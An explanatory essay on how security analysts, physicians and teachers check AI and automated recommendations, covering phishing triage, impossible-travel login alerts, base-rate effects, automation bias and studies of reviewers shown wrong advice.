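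Treating a missed attack as five times as bad as a false alarm is far too low a ratio for a fraudulent change of bank details, because a missed attack may lose the whole payment while a false alarm may only require a phone call to the supplier. The trial made analysts choose between malicious and harmless without the option to ask anyone, so they had to make a final decision even when they were unsure. A company could let the agent close newsletters and delivery notices without human review, but send every request to redirect a payment to a person.

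Attacks are rarer in Microsoft's real queue than in the trial, so reading every email is less worthwhile. If Bono's sample is typical, about 118 of 1,000 reported emails would be malicious. If the agent were as accurate as the one he simulated and analysts behaved as they did in the trial, reading the unflagged emails among those 1,000 would catch about 13 more attacks and produce about 120 false alarms.

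The table also shows that when analysts read the five flagged emails in a queue, as Bono recommends, they remove about half a false alarm on average but also dismiss about half a real attack. The number of errors hardly changes, and a missed attack is usually worse than a false alarm, so the company would have been safer accepting the agent's "malicious" verdicts without review. Analysts who could phone the recipient might do better.

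Bono's headline figure is that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This assumes that the agent is always right, as it was on the 93 emails, and that analysts skip everything it calls harmless. With more attacks in the queue and an agent that makes mistakes, the figure falls to 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from the shorter queue and 17% from the verdicts and explanations.

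He also says that the gain doesn't weaken protection, because recall with the error-prone agent wasn't significantly different from that of unaided analysts. But the trial was too small for that result to show that recall was unaffected. Recall averaged 70% with the agent and 79% without it. After adjusting for experience, the estimated loss was four points, which is more than the three points Bono gives as an example of an acceptable change.

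Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent, so an independent replication would be valuable. The planted misses are another weakness, because he made them from emails that the agent had judged correctly. Emails that really deceive the agent may contain fewer signs of fraud, so people may miss them more often. They may also contain a mistake that only an employee would spot immediately, such as a wrong supplier name. The 46% miss rate could therefore be too low or too high for real errors.

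If nobody reads the emails that the agent closes, the company will also have trouble finding out how many attacks the agent misses. Analysts could estimate this by reading a random sample. They should probably not see the verdict first, since analysts who worked without one missed far fewer attacks. Those analysts also raised more false alarms, but a second check could deal with these.

### When attacks are rare

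Good filters may make the remaining attacks harder for people to catch. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated clerical work involving 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them. They also suggest that an attacker could exploit this effect.

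The experiment had only 33 participants, all students, according to Kaspersky. At a 1% attack rate, each person would have encountered three attacks, so the result for the rarest condition depends on few observations.

In a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the finding with real emails and a larger set of messages. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails each participant saw. The groups did not differ significantly in how many phishing emails they missed or in how well they told phishing from legitimate mail. This single null result doesn't refute the effect, but it leaves open whether the effect occurs in phishing detection.

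Rarity could also explain part of the Microsoft result. Unaided analysts saw the emails in random order, and one in five was an attack. For aware analysts, the agent sorted four of the five attacks to the front, so only one of the remaining 20 emails was malicious. Some may have missed it because they had just cleared a long run of harmless messages, regardless of the agent's verdict. The blind group saw the same order without verdicts, so its miss rate on the planted false negatives would help separate the effect of rarity from that of the verdicts, but Bono's comparison of errors omits that group.

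## Judging an alert about unauthorised access

A criminal who has tricked an employee into revealing a password can log in as that employee. The SOC analyst then has only records of when and where somebody used the account, with no suspicious message to examine. One rule for detecting such break-ins, known as "impossible travel", raises an alert when an account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time between logins.

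### Working through an impossible-travel alert

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, by Roden and Layman, includes this example:

| | Seattle | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Successful logins in the past 24 hours | 4 | 11 |
| Failed logins in the past 24 hours | 1 | 3 |
| Internet provider | Telecom | Telecom |

The closest logins from the two cities were 1.75 hours apart. The cities are more than 8,000 km apart, so nobody could have travelled between them in that time. Either one of the locations is misleading, or the account was in use in two places at once.

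The analyst can start with the locations. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so the login appears to come from the server's city. An employee in Seattle using a VPN server in Moscow could trigger this alert without travelling. The system estimated the likelihood of a VPN at 0%, but the analyst should check that estimate against a list of the VPN servers the company uses. Finding a VPN doesn't prove that a login is harmless, because criminals also use VPNs to hide where they are.

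Mobile networks can also make a login's location misleading. A phone's traffic may reach the internet through its operator's equipment in another city, and a phone abroad often still connects through its home country. An employee on a business trip could therefore appear to be at home on her phone and abroad on her laptop. A login from a cloud host, a business that rents out computers in data centres, may come from a calendar or backup service the employee has connected to her account, or from a machine rented by a criminal. Any trained analyst can think of these explanations, but it takes local knowledge to tell whether the company uses such a service. In this alert, both logins came through ordinary telecom providers, so neither explanation fits well.

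The failed logins are weak evidence. Three failures in Moscow could mean somebody was guessing the password, but people also mistype, and a phone with an old saved password will keep trying it. The 11 successes matter more, since whoever logged in from Moscow had a working password. A run of failures just before the first success would be more suspicious than failures scattered through the day, but the alert gives only totals.

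The alert doesn't include the employee's travel plans. If she is in Moscow this week, the logins there are probably hers, and the ones in Seattle may come from a computer she left running at home that checks her email. If she is in Seattle and knows nothing about the Moscow logins, the analyst has very probably found a break-in. The analyst should phone her rather than email her, because an intruder who controls the account could reply. If she doesn't pick up, the analyst can block the Moscow session until she does, though this will inconvenience her if the session was hers.

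Analysts can waste a lot of time when they lack local knowledge. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. One interviewee described how analysts investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company until they learned that the customer had recently bought that company. Another had been misled by a network that went quiet on Fridays, when the customer's staff didn't work. Another team puzzled over a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

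### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company records 1,000,000 logins, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of the hostile logins and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Analysts therefore receive nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the detector's precision (the share of its alerts that are true) is about 0.9%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *a* the share of harmless cases that the detector flags:

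precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*a*)

When *b* is tiny, precision depends mostly on *a*. Catching all ten hostile logins would raise precision only to 1%. For half of the alerts to be true at 90% sensitivity, the detector could flag only nine harmless logins, or about one in 111,000 instead of one in 1,000.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system's performance. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate, which for a login detector is the share of logins that are attacks. Someone who ignores it may expect nearly all alerts to be true if the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless logins.

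An alert is still useful evidence, because it raises the chance that a login is hostile from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. But *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert is expensive when so many are false, while ignoring them makes the detector useless.

The analyst's checks have to reduce the number of alerts further. Suppose looking for VPNs, mobile networks and cloud hosts rules out 95% of the false alerts and none of the true ones. About 50 false alerts and nine true ones remain, so roughly 15% of the analyst's phone calls will uncover an intruder.

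One interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of alerts were false positives. The researchers found that analysts use "false positive" to mean both false alarms, where there was no real security event, and benign triggers, where the activity matched the rule exactly but had a legitimate reason. For example, an employee in Seattle might set off a benign trigger by using a VPN server in Moscow. Interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

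A false alarm may call for a better rule, while a benign trigger calls for local knowledge, which the company can sometimes build into the rule. For example, it could exempt its own VPN servers, although an intruder who got into the VPN would then escape this check. Some rules are hard to fix either way. One interviewee had a customer that sold a "drop table", probably a folding side table. Those words are also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

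### Accuracy when false alarms outnumber attacks

Roden and Layman tested how the proportion of false alarms affects the people who check alerts. They recruited 52 volunteers at a university, mainly through computing courses and the IT security office, and excluded one who failed an attention check. The participants acted as junior analysts and decided which of 50 impossible-travel alerts to escalate to a senior colleague. A playbook gave them typical travel times, a level of concern for each city and advice on judging alerts. Nobody told them how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

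For 25 participants, half of the alerts were false. For the other 26, 43 of the 50 were false, or 86%.

| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Time for all alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but the experiment doesn't rule out that more false alarms reduce sensitivity. Mean sensitivity was lower with more false alarms (0.69 against 0.78), although median sensitivity was higher. Each participant in the group with 86% false alarms saw only seven real attacks, so a single miss lowered their sensitivity by 14 percentage points.

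The fall in precision was large and statistically significant. Roden and Layman suggest that people who saw few real attacks had less chance to learn what one looks like, or escalated doubtful cases to be safe. The change in the mix of alerts could also explain the fall on its own. Judging by the averages, participants in the 50% group escalated 78% of the true alarms and about 28% of the false ones. At the same rates, participants given seven true alarms and 43 false ones would escalate five or six correctly and about 12 wrongly, for a precision of 0.31. Both groups also made the right decision on about three quarters of their alerts.

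The 86% group averaged 21.4 seconds per alert and the 50% group 15.6. The extra time is harder to attribute to arithmetic, because both groups judged the same number of alerts. Perhaps false alarms take longer to judge than true ones, or perhaps seeing so many of them made participants more careful. Roden and Layman didn't compare the times for true and false alarms between the groups, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

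In real queues, false alarms can make up much more than 86% of alerts. If analysts judged the 1,009 alerts from the million logins as the 50% group judged theirs, they would escalate seven of the nine attacks and about 280 false alarms, so the senior analyst would receive about 40 false alarms for every attack. Unlike the participants, working analysts can phone the employee, but those calls take staff time.

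### Right decisions with wrong reasons

When nearly all alerts are false, an analyst can be right nearly all the time by dismissing every one, so it helps to ask analysts to explain their decisions.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes a study of 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre (SOC). In April 2025, the analysts received six cases based on real alerts from that SOC, along with the usual tools and records, but no AI. They had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and to write down why.

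The analysts made the correct decision 60 times out of 72 (83%). Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed all six would have scored 67%. A footnote describes one of those four as a true alarm, which contradicts the scoring. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls to 75%. Only 22 (39%) of the 57 explanations that accompanied a correct decision identified the actual cause.

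The analysts' ability to explain their decisions varied widely between cases. All 12 correctly dismissed an alert caused by the company's own scheduled security scan, and eight could explain why, because the company's equipment database identified the machine as a scanner. In another case, developers had set off the alert through connections that a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven analysts dismissed it correctly, but only one could say why it was harmless. Some confirmed that the activity had just felt normal. Analysts also gave weak explanations by repeating the alert's name or noting that the system had blocked the action.

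Moosmann and colleagues point out that SOCs need sound reasons for their decisions, to use in handovers between colleagues, incident reports and audits. A wrong reason can also lead to a wrong decision later. Suppose an analyst dismisses the Seattle and Moscow alert because the employee is "probably travelling", when the real cause is a VPN server. The decision is right this time, but the same reasoning would clear an intruder who logs in while another employee is on holiday. The company also won't learn that it should add the VPN server to its records. A colleague who reads the analyst's note will believe the employee is in Moscow, and may treat her next genuine login from Seattle as suspicious.

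The 39% may understate what the analysts knew. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have understood the cause but explained it badly, and most participants said they had too little time. The figure also depends on which explanations the researchers counted as valid, and the three who rated them initially agreed on 82% of their ratings. It comes from only 12 analysts in one SOC, so it is not a general rate.

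Participants with long experience or high confidence did not reliably give good explanations. The strongest analysts compared several details in the logs and checked them against the equipment database. Participants often complained of missing information. Nearly all of what they asked for was in the logs or the database, but they hadn't found it in time.

Staff can also fail to act on a correct alert after the first analyst has taken it seriously. Alahmadi and colleagues, citing an earlier source, describe the 2013 break-in at the American retailer Target, in which attackers installed software to steal customers' card details. Target had bought a $1.6 million detection system some months earlier, and it detected the malicious software. A SOC in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, where staff took no action. The system could also have deleted the software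 automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that scepticism about the alarm may explain why the Minneapolis staff did not act.

### What makes an alert checkable

The people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed complained that commercial tools often hide the logic behind an alarm. An analyst may receive a one-sentence description and have to search the raw network traffic for the cause, which is sometimes impossible because the traffic is encrypted. The researchers used the interviews to derive five properties that an alarm should have. The right-hand column applies them to an impossible travel alert.

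| Property | What it could mean for an impossible-travel alert |
|---|---|
| Reliable | The rule uses up-to-date information on where internet addresses are |
| Explainable | The analyst can see both cities, the time between logins and the rule that applied |
| Analytical | The analyst can put further questions to the data, such as which login came first |
| Contextual | The alert includes the company's VPN servers and the employee's working hours |
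| Transferable | The company can adapt the rule to its own offices and services |

These recommendations are based on what practitioners said they lacked, and the study didn't test whether alerts with these properties lead to better decisions. Moosmann and colleagues' results give some reason to think that context helps, since the scanner in the equipment database produced the best explanations. They also suggest that adding data isn't enough if analysts can't find the relevant part quickly.

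### How much to leave to the machine

Language models can gather much of this context and propose a verdict. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much further practitioners let the models go, using 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three Reddit cybersecurity forums.

Most accounts described AI as an adviser. One senior analyst used it to collect and lay out the context of each alert but didn't let it act. Another team let it handle frequent, low-impact alerts and reviewed only the outliers. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to AI, including one from a security chief whose system could isolate computers and disable accounts by itself. In posts about tasks for which people had adopted AI, scripts and queries (28%) and reports (26%) were more common than triage and incident response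 (18%). Nath and colleagues think practitioners prefer tasks they can control and check easily.

Checking can use up the time that AI saves. One analyst posted that triage had fallen from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, while another said that correcting the AI took nearly four times as much effort as dealing with incidents. Nath and colleagues conclude that unreliability is what limits the AI's autonomy. They couldn't verify who the posters were. Models have also improved since the last posts, so the complaints may not describe today's tools well.

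In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an assistant they built that investigates an alert and drafts a verdict for an analyst to review. In one case it started from an internet address, searched two sets of logs, identified the device and looked up its owner. An analyst handling an impossible-travel alert needs much the same information to know whom to phone.

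Two of the researchers tested the assistant on eight alerts from a university SOC, handling each alert once with it and once without. They report an average time saving of about 40%, but on the second attempt the researcher already knew the case. The four alerts handled first with the assistant took a total of 40 minutes with it and 42 without. A fairer comparison uses only first attempts, which averaged 10 minutes with the assistant and 16 without, though on different alerts. These timings don't show whether a reviewer would notice a wrong verdict.

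A reviewer can also reject a right verdict. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, use a mathematical model to argue that reviewing every alert can lower the number of attacks a company stops. In their model, a set of detectors flags 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. Analysts review some of the alerts, chosen at random, and the system acts automatically on the rest. An analyst confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. If *p* is the share of alerts that analysts review, the share of attacks stopped is:

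0.984 × (0.9*p* + 1 − *p*)

The company stops 97.1% of attacks when analysts review 12% of alerts, but only 88.5% when they review all of them, because they wrongly dismiss a tenth of the true alerts. Analysts in the Microsoft phishing trial also dismissed some real attacks that the agent had correctly flagged.

Full review also reduces the share of harmless events on which the company wrongly acts from 12.6% to 0.7%. If 2% of events are attacks, as in the model, 10,000 events would include 200 attacks. Moving from 12% to full review would let through about 17 more attacks but prevent about 1,170 wrong actions. Full review is better unless a missed attack does more than about 68 times the harm of a wrong action, such as locking an employee out of her account.

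Aljumaily and colleagues recommend reviewing some alerts but not all, but this part of their model doesn't support that. Both kinds of error change linearly with *p*. If each missed attack, wrong action and review has a fixed cost, the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing, unless the costs balance exactly. Reviewing only some alerts makes sense if analysts choose which ones, for example by taking the uncertain ones, but the model selects them at random.

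All of the model's inputs are assumptions, and the most important is that the system acts on every alert that nobody reviews. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. If the company in the model ignored the alerts it didn't review, reviewing 12% of alerts would stop only about 11% of attacks, while reviewing all of them would still stop 88.5%.

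## Judging a recommendation in medicine and teaching

A physician who receives a recommendation starts with an answer, whereas an analyst who receives an alert about a login still has to work out what happened. If software suggests pneumonia for a chest X-ray, the physician may spend the available time deciding whether the shadow on the image fits pneumonia, and conclude that it does, even though it might also fit heart failure or a tumour. A physician who read the X-ray before seeing the suggestion would have to think of explanations, and might consider all three.

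### How a recommendation changes what experts look for

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them, and the extra misses were errors of omission. The experiment was small and included unusually many AI errors, so the true size of the drop is uncertain.

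A recommendation can also affect how experts interpret evidence. The trade publication DHInsights reported on experiments by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave the treatment and saw whether each patient recovered. They judged it moderately effective for patients labelled barely sensitive, even though the results contradicted the labels. They made the same mistake in a second experiment, in which patients recovered just as often without the treatment. Physicians appeared to be no better at spotting the AI's errors than lay people in an earlier study.

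Human advice can mislead people in this way too. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) describe an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but told some of them that it came from an AI. Wrong advice made the clinicians less accurate whether they believed it came from a person or an AI.

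### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

Suppose a hospital's software is right in 90% of cases. A physician who checks every recommendation perfectly will agree with 90% of them, while one who accepts everything unread will agree with all of them. If a manager initially thinks a physician is equally likely to be either type, one agreement should lower the estimated chance that the physician is careful only from 50% to 47%. After 20 agreements in a row, that chance should be about 11%, because a careful physician would probably have objected to something by then.

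Agreement may also say little about whether the recommendation is right. If *e* is again the machine's error rate, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the rate of false objections, the chance that an accepted recommendation is right is:

(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *c*)]

When *c* equals *f*, this is 1 − *e*, the software's accuracy without review. A reviewer's agreement makes a recommendation more credible only if the reviewer rejects wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

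### Radiologists with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

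| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but even they were wrong more than half the time.

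These rates also give a rough idea of what the radiologists' agreement was worth. Assume that everyone who misrated a wrongly advised mammogram had followed the suggestion. Across the 40 mammograms with mixed advice, 70% of the suggestions were right. Agreement from an inexperienced radiologist would leave that figure at 70%, while agreement from a very experienced one would raise it to 78%. (Some radiologists may have rejected the suggestion and chosen another wrong category, in which case their agreement was worth somewhat more.)

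The radiologists always had a suggestion, so the 79.7% includes any help they got from right ones, and the drop to 19.8% doesn't measure the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice. Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in routine screening.

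### Physicians who had training in AI

Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians who knew about the weaknesses of language models would still follow bad advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional sources, and were free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

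*NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026, but the scores here come from the earlier preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Assessors who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the reasoning at an average of 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

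Only half of the flawed set contained errors, so those averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the second group must have scored about 62% on the three with errors, for both reasoning and first-choice diagnosis. The errors therefore lowered scores considerably, but the physicians still reached the right diagnosis in most of those cases.

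The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that occasional bad advice leaves physicians worse off than no advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians with AI training, tested a possible remedy.

### Teachers who could work out the right grade

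In the medical experiments, some participants may have followed wrong advice because they couldn't tell what the right answer was. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a much easier task. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list stating which of its five answers were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade.

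In the harsh version, the teachers' grades were an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade when they thought a colleague had proposed the 5, and 1.59 points when they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated a gap of 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error when teachers thought the 5 came from a colleague. The unadjusted gap is 0.20 points, or 14%. In the lenient version, the average error was 1.94 points when teachers thought a colleague had proposed the grade and 1.82 when they thought an AI had, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

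Teachers therefore corrected an unfairly harsh grade less when they believed it came from an AI, but the label explains only a small part of their error. They could have found the fair grade by counting the correct answers, and anyone who left the 5 unchanged would have been three points off. If few teachers overshot the fair grade, they removed roughly half of the error in the harsh grade under either label, and less than 40% of the error in the lenient one.

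Some of the remaining error may not come from the proposed grade. A teacher may be reluctant to give any student 2 out of 10, and several participants wrote that grading should take account of illness or family circumstances. The experiment didn't include a group that graded the exercise without seeing a proposal, which would have helped separate this reluctance from the influence of the proposed 5.

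Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they saw it as competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing their grades, so they may have been justifying those grades.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who record their own judgement first have something to compare the recommendation with. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this order with 12 people from Taiwanese universities who had teaching experience. The participants rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten features, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasons for each feature, stated how far they agreed, and could revise their own rating. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores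 by at least two points, and 26 of these errors remained after they excluded unclear cases.

Participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They caught unjustified praise somewhat more often (51%) than unjustified criticism (40%).

Participants revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. Leaving a rating unchanged isn't necessarily a failure to act, because participants had made their ratings before seeing the AI's score and usually had no reason to change them when they noticed that the score was wrong.

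A better measure of harm is how often participants moved their ratings towards the planted error. Only 17% of the revised ratings did, or about 11 of all 312 ratings on those items. Most of the errors that participants missed therefore didn't affect their final ratings.

Answering first doesn't always protect people. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues also answered first, and many gave up a right answer when a chatbot argued against it. Dong and colleagues warned their participants to verify the AI's scores rather than copy them, and asked them to state their agreement before revising anything. Either step may have helped, and it may also have helped that no chatbot was trying to persuade them.

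Participants objected to 44% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, so a college that used their objections to correct the AI's scores would reduce errors only if more than about 18% of the scores were wrong. Six of the AI's 86 unaltered scores (7%) were more than a point away from the researchers' reference rating. At that rate, acting on every objection would remove about three errors per 100 scores and introduce about nine. This estimate is too pessimistic if some of the objections counted as false were fair, since the researchers treated any score within a point of the reference as correct.

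The unaltered scores seem to have helped the participants, whose average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment. Some of this improvement may come from practice, which can't be ruled out because nobody rated the videos twice without AI. The reference ratings may also have been influenced by the AI, because the researcher who set them had read its comments. Against references based only on the participants' blind ratings, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

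Teaching experience did not make up for a lack of subject knowledge. In one case, the AI detected that a biology video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 participants had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough biology to judge.

### Where AI assistance has improved results

The strongest evidence that experts can benefit from AI recommendations comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. It compared AI-supported reading with standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez summarises the results for 105,934 women, including the final analysis, which *The Lancet* published in 2026.

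| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings matter because the last screening missed some of them. The trial established that AI support did not make these cancers meaningfully more common, although the small reduction could be due to chance. It did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer, and it covered only one AI system in one national programme.

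MASAI's results are compatible with the eye-tracking experiment. Suppose an AI system marks 90 out of 100 cancers. If readers' sensitivity for the other ten falls from 71% to 39%, they miss about three more cancers. But if the marks help them find four more of the 90, they find more cancers overall. A trial that counts all the cancers will then show a benefit, even though the readers have become worse at finding the ones that the AI misses.

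AI has also helped in colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths while a physician examines the bowel. In a trial with 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In a trial with 1,058 patients by Wang and colleagues, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. (Whether physicians who use such software lose some of their unaided skill is a separate matter.)

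*Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* reports a similar result in education. Teachers classified medical exam questions by the kind of thinking each required. They tended to follow an AI that was 95% accurate, and their own accuracy rose. Following nearly every suggestion is effective when the AI is that accurate, but it doesn't show that the teachers would have noticed the 5% that were wrong.

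Evidence from real clinics suggests that physicians don't always copy what an AI shows them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in China. Some patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Their diagnoses agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7% of the cases the researchers examined. Clear disagreement was rare, and in most of the remaining cases the specialists' notes were blank.

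A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on patients who hadn't. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the specialists didn't simply adopt the chatbot's text, despite an agreement rate of two thirds after 15 seconds of reading. However, the reports contained no planted errors, so the trial doesn't show what the specialists would have done with a wrong diagnosis. If the chatbot mostly suggested what they would have concluded anyway, their notes would look the same whether or not they had relied on it.

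### When experts gain little from good advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 hardly helped physicians, although the model alone did much better than they did. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use conventional sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps.

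The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was two percentage points, with a plausible range from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The scoring rewarded well-supported reasoning as well as the diagnosis, so this score doesn't mean that GPT-4 diagnosed 92% of the cases correctly.

One explanation is that the physicians rejected good advice, which would be under-reliance. Another is that they never received good advice. The researchers carefully developed the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. The physicians wrote their own without training, and 14 of the 50 had used the model at most once before. The trial didn't test either explanation.

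GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial took place in late 2023. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* describes a 2026 paper in *Science* in which a language model again did better than physicians. Results for physicians who use such models have been more varied. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI or use it in a collaborative workflow.

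Radiologists can also give an AI's predictions too little weight, as Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although both may rest on the same image. If a fold of skin looks like a tumour to the radiologist, it may look like one to the AI as well, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judgements.

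### Whether experience predicts who benefits

In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong advice, but experienced people don't necessarily gain most from AI overall. Yu and colleagues (2024) studied how AI's effect varies between radiologists. A summary by the software company Evolution AI appears to describe their work. According to the summary, years of experience, specialist training and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

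By contrast, in an older mammography study by Povyakalo and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues cite, computer prompts raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six best by 14.5 points.

Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, whereas the other two studies measured the overall effect of assistance. Experts may be harder to mislead on any given case and still lose more from assistance overall, because they start with more right answers that the AI could lead them to change and fewer wrong ones it could correct. A hospital therefore can't assume that either senior or junior staff will gain from a tool. It would have to test both groups with and without it.

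### Why review works in some studies and fails in others

Sánchez proposes that whether an AI system helps depends on how hard its output is to check. Colonoscopy software marks a spot that the physician can look at. A language model gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently. This would explain why colonoscopy software helped while GPT-4 did not. It also fits the mammography results, since Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists a category rather than a mark to inspect.

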